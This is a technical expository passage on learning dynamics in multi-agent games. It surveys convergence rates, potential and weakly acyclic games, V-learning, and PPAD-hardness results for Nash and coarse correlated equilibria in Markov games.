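With a fixed temperature τ, the players end up only near an equilibrium, because under the softmax policy they keep playing inferior actions. The theorem bounds the final error in the values by a multiple of τ. For γ = 0.9 and two actions per player, this multiple is at least 290. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value exceeds 10, so the bound is informative only for temperatures below about 0.03. The corresponding guarantee for policies applies to a weighted average of the policies used in training. If the temperature falls to zero at a suitable rate, the players can converge to an exact equilibrium.

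The algorithm is also "rational", meaning it learns a best response if the opponent's policy converges. But the theorem holds only in the limit and gives no convergence rate. It assumes that the players keep visiting every state and that both follow the scheme.

Ozdaglar and colleagues present a related rule, fictitious play with the same separation of speeds, for players who see each other's actions. It converges to an exact equilibrium when the players know the rewards and transitions. If they have to learn these by taking a random action with probability ε, the bound on the error in the values is 3,800ε for γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1.

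### How fast the current policies converge

A last-iterate guarantee has to rule out the outward spiral that gradient learners produce in matching pennies. Most methods do this by regularisation, which adds a pull towards random play. Suppose that the players in matching pennies also take a small step back towards even odds each time:

x ← x + 0.1(y − τx)

y ← y − 0.1(x + τy)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − 0.1τ)² + 0.01. For τ = 0.2 this is 0.97, so over 100 steps the distance falls from 0.1 to 0.022, whereas without the pull it grows to 0.16. The pull doesn't shift the limit in matching pennies, because the equilibrium is even odds. In other games it shifts the limit away from the equilibrium, so τ has to shrink during training, which weakens the stabilising effect. This trade-off is one reason proven rates are slow.

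The usual measure of progress is the duality gap, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response, at the worst starting state. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, compares rates for players who see only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. (This is a different Zhang from the one who machine-checked the Q-learning proof.) The earlier results come from Wei and colleagues in 2021, Chen and colleagues in 2024, and *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023). Here ν is any fixed positive number:

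| Result | Which policies it covers | Gap after t samples | Extra data to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Final policies of a run | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Chen and colleagues | Final policies of a run, on average | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning* | Policies at every step | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | More than 512 times |
| Zhang | Policies at every step | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |

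Zhang's algorithm holds the value estimates fixed until the players have visited every state at least once, so the game at a rarely visited state doesn't change several times between two visits. It regularises with a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. The algorithm lowers this penalty over time, but more slowly when the value estimates lag behind.

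The full bound on the gap, without constants and logarithms, is

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4))

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions and L bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other. With two actions each, L = 9, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, reaching a gap of 1 takes about 2.6 × 10¹² steps, when the gap can't exceed 10 in any case. The result therefore matters more as a proof that independent learners can reach equilibrium at a polynomial rate than as a guide to training times.

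The bound L has to hold under every pair of policies, so it fails if either player can keep the game away from some state. This excludes any game with an irreversible move, including the heads-or-tails game above if its end counts as a state. For Markov games without such an assumption, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning* uses weaker notions of convergence. One of them, path convergence, requires the average gap along the path of play to shrink, but the gap is computed as if both players followed equilibrium policies from the next step on.

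The zero-sum condition is much less helpful with three or more players, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a third player who has no choices and receives minus the total of the other two. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, Ma (2026) studies a narrower class of games in which the condition still helps. In these games, each player's reward is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player interactions, all players' rewards sum to zero, and only players who interact with everyone can influence the next state. For games with N players, up to A actions per player and a fixed number of steps H, Ma gives an update rule whose final policies form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after about N²H³ log(A)/ε iterations. The players must know the model and announce their policies after every update. Without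 a fixed number of steps, finding an equilibrium in which policies depend only on the state is PPAD-hard even in this class.

### Potential games

In cooperative problems, what stabilises learning is a shared direction of improvement. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ_s of the joint policy such that, for every agent i and starting state s,

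Φ_s(π_i, π₋ᵢ) − Φ_s(π_i′, π₋ᵢ) = V_i,s(π_i, π₋ᵢ) − V_i,s(π_i′, π₋ᵢ)

V_i,s is agent i's expected return from s, and π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. Whenever one agent changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. If all agents receive the same reward, Φ is simply their common return. But their interests needn't be identical. Chicken has a potential, even though each driver would like the other to give way:

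| | Column stays | Column leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays** | 0 | 2 |
| **Row leaves** | 2 | 1 |

For example, if the other driver leaves, switching from leaving to staying raises a driver's payoff from 6 to 7 and Φ from 1 to 2. Matching pennies has no potential because its players' improving moves form a cycle, so Φ would have to rise at every move and still return to its starting value.

Agent i's return equals the potential Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies, so its return and Φ have the same gradient with respect to its own policy. When all agents simultaneously follow the gradients of their own returns, their steps together form one gradient step on Φ. No agent has to know Φ or observe the others.

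In a game with a potential Φ, each agent's environment still changes as the others learn, but with small enough steps, the agents don't undo each other's progress. As long as some agent could gain more than ε by deviating, a step raises Φ by at least a constant times ε². Since Φ is bounded, the agents reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after at most on the order of 1/ε² steps. The argument also requires that a single agent have no suboptimal stationary points when the others are fixed. Agent i then faces an MDP, where a policy with no uphill direction is optimal if every state can be reached from the starting states used in training and the agent adjusts its action probabilities directly.

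When agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, the guarantee of Leonardos and colleagues requires on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, reduce this to the order of 1/ε⁵ samples from ordinary play, or 1/ε⁴ with a simulator. Their results also cover goals that aren't sums of rewards, such as making the combined visits of a team of robots match a target map.

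These theorems guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, but it may be a poor one. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game gives both agents the same reward, so it is a potential game. Its potential has one local maximum at the joint action worth 11 and another at the one worth 7. If both agents start from uniformly random policies and take small exact gradient steps, they follow much the same path as the Q-learners in the previous section and end at the outcome worth 7, which is 36% less than they could receive. This result is consistent with the theorems and occurs without any noise or failure to explore.

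It can be hard to tell whether a problem is a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues construct Markov games that are not Markov potential games even though every state, taken alone, is a potential game. This happens because actions also affect which state comes next. They also give an example of a Markov potential game in which some states are purely competitive.

### Weakly acyclic games

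A weaker condition, weak acyclicity, is enough for learners that switch between deterministic policies. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any deterministic joint policy, some sequence of moves leads to a deterministic equilibrium, where each move switches a single agent to a best response. Other sequences of moves may cycle. Potential games are weakly acyclic because every best-response switch that improves an agent's return raises Φ, and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

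Arslan and Yüksel gave a learning rule for this class in 2017. They also called it decentralised Q-learning, but it differs from the algorithm of Sayin and colleagues. Training uses the long agreed phases mentioned in the previous section. During each phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from some exploration, while it learns its Q-table. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is no longer a best response switches to a best response with probability 1 − λ and keeps its old policy with probability λ, called the "inertia".

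Inertia matters because agents that switch at the same time can keep missing an equilibrium. If both drivers in Chicken stay, each learns that it should have left. Without inertia, both then leave, then both stay, and so on forever. With λ = 0.5, exactly one driver switches with probability 0.5 after each phase, and the two are then in equilibrium. The chance that they are still out of equilibrium after ten phases is 1 in 1,024. In any weakly acyclic game, inertia gives the agents some chance of moving one at a time along a path to equilibrium. If the phases are long enough and exploration is rare enough, the agents end up at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

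The agents have to agree on when phases end, which may be impractical if different people deploy them. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes this requirement by using a constant learning rate. Without synchronisation, another agent may switch policies in the middle of an agent's phase, so some of the data in the Q-table reflect the other agent's old policy. A constant learning rate discards such data quickly. At a rate of 0.1, their weight in an entry falls to 0.5% after 50 further updates. Inertia makes it likely enough that no agent switches while these updates happen. Because a constant rate leaves some noise in the estimates, the guarantee again holds with high probability under suitably chosen parameters.

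The same methods have weaker guarantees outside weakly acyclic games. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that in general games such learners can be shown to end up inside a set of joint policies that is closed under best responses, but may cycle within it. Matching pennies, for example, has no deterministic equilibrium for them to settle on.

### Which equilibrium the learners reach

If a game has several equilibria, details of the algorithm can affect which one the agents find. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) change Arslan and Yüksel's rule in two ways. After each phase, the table that an agent acts on moves only a fraction α of the way towards the newly learned table. The agent also learns action values that account for its continued exploration. For any fixed exploration rate and long enough phases, they prove convergence in weakly acyclic games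 to an equilibrium among policies that all include this exploration.

They then study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player remembers only whether both cooperated in the last round. For some discount factors and exploration rates, there are two equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other, called Grim Trigger, a player cooperates if both cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. Changing α doesn't eliminate either equilibrium but does change how often training ends at each.

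With small updates, an agent changes its action only once the gap between two entries in its acting table has changed sign. If an entry leads by 1, the sign changes more than twice as quickly when the newly learned values put it 3 behind as when they put it 1 behind. The size of each agent's preference therefore determines which agent switches first, and that switch changes what is best for the other. With full replacement (α = 1), only the sign of a preference matters. In the limit of small updates, Martucci and colleagues use these differences in value to derive bounds on each equilibrium's share of starting points. Slower updating can favour cooperation or defection, depending on the pay-offs. A designer who lowers a learning rate to make training more stable may therefore also change its outcome.

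### Exploration as a stabiliser in networks

Enough exploration can make learning converge even without a zero-sum structure or a potential. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, study agents on a network who play the same one-step game with each of their neighbours and add up the payoffs. Each agent uses softmax Q-learning with temperature T. They analyse a continuous-time version of the algorithm, and prove that play converges from any starting point to a unique limit if every agent's temperature satisfies

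T > δ · ρ(G)

Here δ measures how far the game is from being zero-sum. It is the spectral norm of A + Bᵀ, where A and B are the two sides' payoff matrices, each with the agent's own actions as rows. In a zero-sum game, B = −Aᵀ, so δ = 0 and any positive temperature is enough. The other factor, ρ(G), is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere.

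For example, suppose that two neighbours each get 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise. Then δ = 2, and the thresholds for 200 agents are:

| Network | ρ(G) | Convergence proved for T above |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, with two neighbours each | 2 | 4 |
| Star, with one agent linked to all others | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| Complete, with everyone linked | 199 | 398 |

On a ring, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents. In large random networks that aren't too sparse, ρ(G) is close to the average number of neighbours, so a designer can keep the threshold low by limiting connections, for example by reducing the radio range of a robot swarm. Part of the growth in the table comes from larger payoffs, however, because an agent with 199 neighbours can earn about 100 times as much as one with two. In experiments, Leonte and colleagues found convergence with 200 agents in sparse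 networks, whereas an earlier study reported failures at low exploration rates with as few as five agents who all interacted.

The limit is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays a softmax of its expected payoffs given the others' play. This approaches a Nash equilibrium as T goes to zero but can be far from one at the temperatures that the theorem requires. In the ring example, the only such equilibrium above the threshold is for everyone to choose at random. Each agent then earns 1 on average, when coordination would give it 2. The theorem guarantees convergence here by requiring so much exploration that the agents can't coordinate. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and on this ring the random outcome is already the only equilibrium for T above 1.)

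Bias also appears in zero-sum games, where learning converges at any temperature. In a single round of the earlier heads-or-tails game, Player 1 should show heads 40% of the time. Player 1 instead settles at 41% when T = 0.1 and at 49% when T = 1.

### General games and V-learning

For games with no special structure, the attainable target is a CCE, which agents can approach by keeping their regret low. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given what the others did. If agents repeat a one-step game and each one's average regret is at most ε, the record of joint play, with each round equally likely, is an ε-approximate CCE, because no agent could have gained more than ε per round by committing in advance to one action. Some algorithms keep an agent's regret low however the others behave, even if it sees only its own rewards,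 so no agent has to assume that its environment is stationary.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends this to Markov games with episodes of H steps. Each agent runs a separate low-regret algorithm for every state and time step. It feeds this algorithm the reward just received plus its current estimate of the next state's value. It also adds a bonus for rarely visited states to encourage exploration. Unlike Q-learning, V-learning stores one value for each state and time step and none for actions, so its tables don't grow with the number of joint actions.

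With S states, at most A actions for any one agent and an allowed error of ε, the number of episodes needed to find a CCE is of the order

H⁵SA/ε²

up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on the number of agents. Earlier centralised methods needed on the order of H⁴S²/ε² episodes times the number of joint actions. For ten agents with ten actions each, H = 10, S = 10 and ε = 1, that comes to 10¹⁶ episodes, compared with 10⁷ for V-learning. A variant of V-learning reaches the stricter correlated equilibrium with A² in place of A.

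V-learning outputs a random mixture of the agents' past policies, not their final policies. To execute it, the agents first draw a training episode at random. At each step, they then draw one of the earlier visits to the current state, with more weight on recent visits, and each agent acts by the policy it was using at that visit. The agents must store their past policies and make the same random draws, because the guarantee concerns the combinations of policies that occurred together.

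In Chicken, drawing past rounds separately can destroy the equilibrium, even though each driver stays and leaves as often as before. Suppose the drivers took turns during training, with one staying while the other left. If they draw the same past round, each earns 4.5 on average, and neither could earn more than 4 by committing to a fixed action. If they draw separately, they crash a quarter of the time and each earns 3.75 on average, so each would do better by always leaving. The drivers can therefore train in a decentralised way, but they need a common source of random numbers at execution.

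Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because the players' average behaviours at a CCE form a Nash equilibrium, even when the players randomise separately. Neither player can improve on its CCE payoff by committing to a fixed policy against the other's average behaviour, so each player's average behaviour holds the other to its value. V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium of such a game with the same order of episodes.

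V-learning's output policies depend on more than the current state, because each draw restricts later draws. Finding a CCE whose policies depend only on the current state can be much harder, as the next section explains.

The table sets out the main guarantees. "Own data" means the state and the agent's own actions and rewards.

| Class of game | Algorithm | Information needed | Target | Mode of convergence |
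|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Minimax-Q | Own data, opponent's actions, knowledge that the game is zero-sum | Nash equilibrium values | Almost surely, in the limit |
| Two-player zero-sum | Decentralised Q-learning (Sayin and colleagues) | Own data | Near a Nash equilibrium, with an error bound proportional to the temperature | Values and average policies, in the limit |
| Two-player zero-sum, every state always reachable | Regularised learning (Zhang) | Own data | Nash equilibrium | Last iterate, gap of order t^(−1/4) |
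| Zero-sum with pairwise interactions, fixed horizon | Regularised policy updates (Ma) | Full model and all current policies | ε-approximate Nash equilibrium | Last iterate, about 1/ε iterations |
| Markov potential games | Independent policy gradient | Own gradient, or own data | Some ε-approximate Nash equilibrium | Reached within about 1/ε² exact steps, or 1/ε⁶ sampled ones |
| Weakly acyclic | Decentralised Q-learning (Arslan and Yüksel), with or without synchronised phases | Own data | Some deterministic Nash equilibrium | Current policies, with high probability |
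| One-step games on a network, T above the threshold | Softmax Q-learning | Expected payoff of each own action | Quantal response equilibrium | Last iterate, in continuous time |
| Any Markov game with a fixed horizon | V-learning | Own data, plus shared random draws at execution | ε-approximate CCE | Mixture of past policies, about H⁵SA/ε² episodes |

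## What is proved impossible or intractable in general games

V-learning reaches a CCE in any Markov game with a fixed horizon, but the agents need shared random draws to execute the CCE. Researchers have long looked for a stronger guarantee, such as a rule that leads independent learners to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Their negative results are of two kinds, which people often confuse. An impossibility theorem, such as the undecidability of planning in infinite-horizon POMDPs, shows that no rule of a certain kind exists, even with unlimited time. An intractability theorem shows only that no fast rule exists, and it usually rests on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ PPAD. P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, and PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.

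### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, "uncoupled" rule for repeated one-step games leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, a player may react to everyone's current policy and to its own payoffs, but not to the other players' payoffs.

Matching pennies shows the difficulty. As before, let x and y be each player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, so that the first player gains xy and the second gains −xy. Suppose that, for a fixed number c between −1 and 1, the second player also receives c for showing heads and pays c for showing tails. Its gain becomes cy − xy, so it is indifferent only when x = c, and the only equilibrium is x = c, y = 0.

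The first player's payoffs are the same for every c, so an uncoupled rule has to move the first player in the same way in all these games. If the players are to stay at an equilibrium once they reach it, the first player must stand still whenever y = 0, whatever x is. With the roles swapped, the same argument shows that the second player must stand still whenever x = 0. Near the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, the rule is therefore approximately

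dx/dt = ay, dy/dt = bx

for some constants a and b. If a and b have opposite signs, the players circle the equilibrium, and if they have the same sign, most starting points lead away from it. Neither equation has a term that pulls a player back towards its own equilibrium policy. The regularised learners in the previous section did have such a term, but it pulled x towards 0, which is the wrong place for every other value of c.

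Randomness and memory can make convergence possible. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2006 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell in which a random uncoupled rule converges almost surely to approximate equilibria. A simple search in matching pennies illustrates how this can happen. Each player picks one of 11 evenly spaced probabilities of heads at random and plays it for a long block of rounds. A player keeps its probability if no fixed action would have earned it over 0.1 more per round, and otherwise picks again. Both players keep their choices only when each plays heads with probability 1/2, so the search stops there.

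This search reaches the equilibrium only by chance. Each time both players pick again at once, they have a 1 in 121 chance of finding it. With ten players and one suitable combination, the chance would be about 1 in 26 billion. More efficient searches exist, but none can be fast in every game unless PPAD problems have fast randomised algorithms. Even for two players, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the number of actions grows.

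### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Milionis and colleagues give the players much more information. Their rules may use everyone's payoffs and unlimited computation, as long as the next policies depend continuously on the current ones and on nothing else, which excludes memory and randomness. They prove that no such rule converges, in a strict sense, to the Nash equilibria of this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
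|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has many tied payoffs. Against row 1, for example, columns 1 and 3 both give the column player a payoff of 1, and row 1 is a best response to any mixture of the two, so row 1 paired with any such mixture is an equilibrium. The game has six deterministic equilibria, and lines of mixed equilibria join them into a closed loop.

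The space of all policy pairs has no hole. A rule that drew every pair towards the loop and kept it there would continuously squeeze this space into a thin ring, which has a hole. This is impossible for the same reason that you cannot press a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it. Some policy pairs must therefore stay away from the loop. The formal proof compares the Conley index, an algebraic invariant, of the loop with that of the whole space.

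"Converge" here rules out both cycles and near-cycles, which are closed paths made of steps of the rule and arbitrarily small nudges. Suppose the players head straight for the equilibrium at row 2 and column 2, and stop if they meet another equilibrium on the way. Every run then ends at an equilibrium. But small nudges could carry the players along the loop to row 1 and column 1, and one more nudge would send them back across the middle to where they started. This near-cycle passes through policies that are not equilibria, so the rule does not converge in this sense.

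The theorem is narrower than the claim it is often cited for, that no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. The abstract of the paper that proves the theorem comes close to making that claim too. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain the difference in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. The theorem concerns a degenerate game, meaning one where some mixture of k actions leaves the opponent with more than k best responses. (In the game above, column 2 alone makes all three rows best responses.) Almost all games are nondegenerate, because a small random change in the payoffs removes such ties. The theorem also depends on the strict definition. If it is enough that every run ends at an equilibrium, a rule that heads straight for one equilibrium works in every game, including this one.

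Milionis and colleagues also prove that, for a set of games with positive measure, no rule converges in the strict sense to exactly the set of ε-approximate equilibria. In the game above, these equilibria form a thick ring around the loop, and a slight change in the payoffs removes the exact ties without closing the hole in the ring. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the hole persists up to at least ε = 0.09. This result still depends on the strict definition, which requires every approximate equilibrium to be a possible resting place of the rule. A rule that leads from every starting point to a single exact equilibrium would therefore not meet the definition, although it would be good enough for most users.

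### Convergent rules that are hard to compute

Convergent rules for nondegenerate games therefore exist, but the known ones require the players to already know the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues describe two families of such rules.

In the simpler family, the players pick one equilibrium and move towards it in a straight line. The other family uses all the equilibria. Chicken, for example, has three. If both drivers are equally likely to stay, the rule moves them towards the mixed equilibrium. Otherwise, it moves them towards the equilibrium in which the driver more likely to stay always stays. When the two probabilities are nearly equal, the rule blends the two directions to stay continuous. The same construction works in any nondegenerate game, because the number of equilibria is odd and the rule can divide the space into slices around them.

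A player can follow a rule in practice only if it can compute each step in a reasonable time. Biggar and colleagues call a rule locally tractable if one step takes time polynomial in the size of the game. Under the straight-line rule, an equilibrium must lie on the line through the current policies in the direction of movement, so computing one step narrows the search to that line. With two players, the equilibrium conditions along a line reduce to quadratic inequalities in one unknown, which a computer can solve quickly. If the straight-line rule were locally tractable in all games, one could therefore find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, and P would equal PPAD.

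For the other family, the direction from a random point almost surely points straight to an equilibrium if the game has only one, and almost surely misses them all if it has several. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast randomised test of whether a game has a unique equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so the complexity classes NP and RP would be equal, which few researchers believe.

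Neither argument covers rules that have not yet been invented. Biggar and colleagues give a partial general result for rules that have a measure of progress, a quantity that changes in the same direction at every step until play reaches an equilibrium, as Φ does in potential games. They prove that if both the rule and the measure were easy to compute in every game, finding a Nash equilibrium would reduce to local search, which improves a score until no further improvement is possible. PPAD would then equal the smaller class CLS, and most researchers expect the two to differ.

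Their general conjecture is that if every game has a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium, then P = PPAD. It remains open. The known hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium doesn't settle it, because a rule might take exponentially many steps, each easy to compute.

Biggar and colleagues also explain why a proof may be difficult. Most arguments of this kind treat the rule as a black box and use its answers at a modest number of points to find an equilibrium. But an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which players shift probability towards actions that earn more than their current average. The questioner could compute these steps without the rule, so the answers add no information. This dynamic can cycle, but if P ≠ PPAD, there are games where some convergent rule agrees with it at every queried point. Such a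 proof therefore couldn't distinguish a convergent rule from a non-convergent one.

### CCEs that depend only on the current state

In a one-step game, linear programming finds an exact CCE in polynomial time, and low-regret learners approach one. No polynomial-time method is known for finding a CCE in general Markov games when policies must be stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state.

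Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2, which gives an effective horizon of two steps. The hardness holds for some constant error ε if no player may gain more than ε by deviating, whatever the starting state. If gains are measured only from a given distribution of starting states, the proof requires either an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states, or the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

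In turn-based games, a stationary CCE is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The traffic light in Chicken helps because both drivers act at once and the light can correlate their random choices. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous choices to correlate. In Zinkevich and colleagues' game of "keep" and "send", a joint stationary policy specifies actions for both players in each state, but the action of the player whose turn it isn't has no effect. Payoffs therefore depend only on the probability that Player 1 sends in state 1 and the probability that Player 2 sends in state 2. If the players randomise independently with the probabilities from a CCE, every payoff and every gain from deviating stays the same, so their independent policies form a Nash equilibrium.

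The problem becomes much easier if policies may also depend on the step number. The players can then ignore distant rewards, solve the last remaining step as a one-step game, use its values to solve the step before, and work backwards. This method doesn't work for stationary policies, because the policy for a state must be consistent with future values that depend on that same policy.

Daskalakis and colleagues also give a learning algorithm, SPoCMAR, that finds a CCE in this easier class when the game is unknown. It requires the players to share randomness and takes on the order of H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, where H is the horizon and A is the largest number of actions for one player. For H = S = A = 10 and ε = 1, this is 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁷ for V-learning. With the extra data, SPoCMAR learns simpler policies, which depend only on the current state and the step number.

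Stationary CCEs are hard to find even when players act at once, not only when turn-taking makes them Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two-player games in which both players affect the rewards but one of them, the controller, determines all the transitions. Because the players act at once, correlation between their choices can matter, and a CCE need not be a Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete, meaning it is PPAD-hard and also belongs to PPAD. In the paper's construction, the other player earns a reward for matching the controller's action, while the controller cares mainly about where the game goes next. These incentives force any CCE to encode the solution of a hard circuit problem.

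In games with a single controller, the players can avoid this hardness by sharing one random draw before play begins. The controller's policy alone determines how often each state occurs, so the players can first run efficient low-regret algorithms, then draw one of their past policy profiles to follow. This gives a CCE, but the draw links their behaviour across states, which a stationary joint policy can't do.

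### Independent learning without shared randomness

A single shared draw isn't enough in general Markov games. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* whether agents could all run the same efficient algorithm independently and each achieve low regret. If they could, the list of policies they used in training would itself be an approximate CCE, as in one-step games, and V-learning's procedure for extracting a policy would be unnecessary.

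They proved that, unless P = PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in all two-player games if the agents' policies depend only on the state and step number. For policies that may use the whole history of the episode, they proved a similar result for three-player games, under the slightly stronger assumption that some PPAD problems have no fast randomised algorithm. Both results hold even if a central program is given the whole game and chooses everyone's policies, provided that the players randomise independently within each episode.

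The proof shows that a short list of independent policies is a poor way to coordinate. Suppose the players draw one of T past episodes and follow its policies. A deviating player can watch the others, work out which episode they probably drew, and best-respond to their policies. Identifying the episode takes on the order of log T steps, so even a list of a million policies offers little protection in a long enough game. Foster and colleagues build a Markov game in which the players repeat a one-step game many times. Such deviations are unprofitable only if the players are close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game at some point, and an algorithm could then find that equilibrium by searching the list.

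The argument applies to the policies that V-learning uses during training, but not to its final output, because that output has the players make new shared draws at every step. Unless P = PPAD, in some games at least one agent could have earned substantially more over the whole of training by following a single alternative policy. In some restricted settings, agents can achieve low regret if each compares itself only with policies that ignore the history, but an agent that watches its opponents can often do better than any of those policies.

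Foster and colleagues also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that if the game is unknown and has m players, any method that produces a low-regret list of this kind needs a number of episodes exponential in m. V-learning avoids this exponential growth by using shared randomness, and its bound doesn't grow with the number of players.

The table compares the forms a CCE can take in a general Markov game with a finite or effectively finite horizon, except that the first row concerns games without an end:

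| Form of the CCE | Shared random draws at execution | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint policy that depends only on the state | At every step | PPAD-hard with two players |
| Joint policy that depends on the state and step number | At every step | Polynomial |
| V-learning's mixture of past policies | At every step | Polynomial |
| Short list of independent policies | Once, at the start | PPAD-hard with two players, if policies depend only on the state and step number |

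### Low regret at an exponential price

These theorems leave room for independent learners that are slow. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give an algorithm for any Markov game with horizon H, in which the agents share no information or random draws during training. After T episodes, the list of policies is an approximate CCE with an error of order

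T^(−3/(3H+1))

The guarantee covers deviations that use the whole history. In the basic version, after every episode, each agent observes the exact value of each of its actions in every state under the policies that everyone just used.

The algorithm runs a separate learner for each agent, state and step. Each learner shifts probability towards actions with better values, using the last episode's values to predict the next episode's. The main difficulty is that changing the policy at an early step changes how often later states occur, which alters the problem that later learners face. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore make learners at earlier steps update more slowly. With H = 3 and about 2,150 episodes, the step sizes for the first, second and third steps are in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100.

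This separation of speeds becomes very expensive as the horizon grows. Without constants, the bound gives:

| Horizon H | Episodes for an error of 0.1 | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 2,150 | 10 times |
| 5 | 215,000 | 40 times |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1,290 times |

The constants matter because the formula raises them to the same power as 1/ε. For two players with two actions each and the most favourable overall step size, the full bound is about 2 × 10¹³ episodes for H = 3 and around 10⁵⁷ for H = 10. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may need fewer episodes on a particular game.

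In a second version, each agent uses only its own states, actions and costs. The agents keep their policies fixed for blocks of episodes and estimate action values from the results, so they need a common schedule even though they exchange no messages. They must also reach every state with at least some minimum probability whenever they all explore a little. The number of episodes depends on the horizon as before, with additional polynomial factors.

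With a fixed discount factor γ, the agents can cut each episode off after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), which makes the number of episodes quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, they need 6 steps per episode if γ = 0.5 and 51 if γ = 0.9. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 2 × 10⁸ episodes for γ = 0.5 and 6 × 10⁶⁶ for γ = 0.9. The bound therefore shows how the difficulty grows with accuracy, but it doesn't give a practical training time for a typical discount factor.

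Yorulmaz and colleagues also rule out a polynomial bound, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, a conjecture that the standard PPAD problem takes exponential time. Under this assumption, for any fixed rational discount factor between 0 and 1 and any polynomial limit on the length of the list, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a list of independent policies that forms a CCE if the permitted error shrinks as a suitable inverse power of the size of the game. The proof places one of Foster and colleagues' hard games at the start of a discounted game and makes everything after it irrelevant. Like Foster and colleagues' result, this one applies even to a central program that knows the game, but not to methods such as V-learning and SPoCMAR, whose players share random draws at every step.

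## Several learners with hidden information

The agents in the last three sections all see the state. In games such as poker, each agent has only its own observations, and knowing the rules is no longer enough to compute a belief about the state.

Kuhn poker, a small card game that researchers often use as a test case, shows why. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Player 1 either bets another chip or checks, which means betting nothing. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 has the same choice. After either player bets, the other either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

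Suppose Player 1 holds the queen and checks, and Player 2 bets. If Player 2 always bets with the king and never with the jack, the probability that it holds the jack is 0. If it also bets with the jack a third of the time, the probability is 1/4. Player 1's correct belief therefore depends on Player 2's policy, which changes during training. The players also hold different beliefs because they have seen different cards. Unless they share information, they cannot both compute and plan from a common belief state.

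### Why teams find it so hard

This problem arises even when the agents' interests don't conflict. In a decentralised POMDP, all agents receive the same reward, but each must choose its actions based only on its own history. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding an optimal joint policy with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The result dates from 2000, and a longer journal version followed in 2002.

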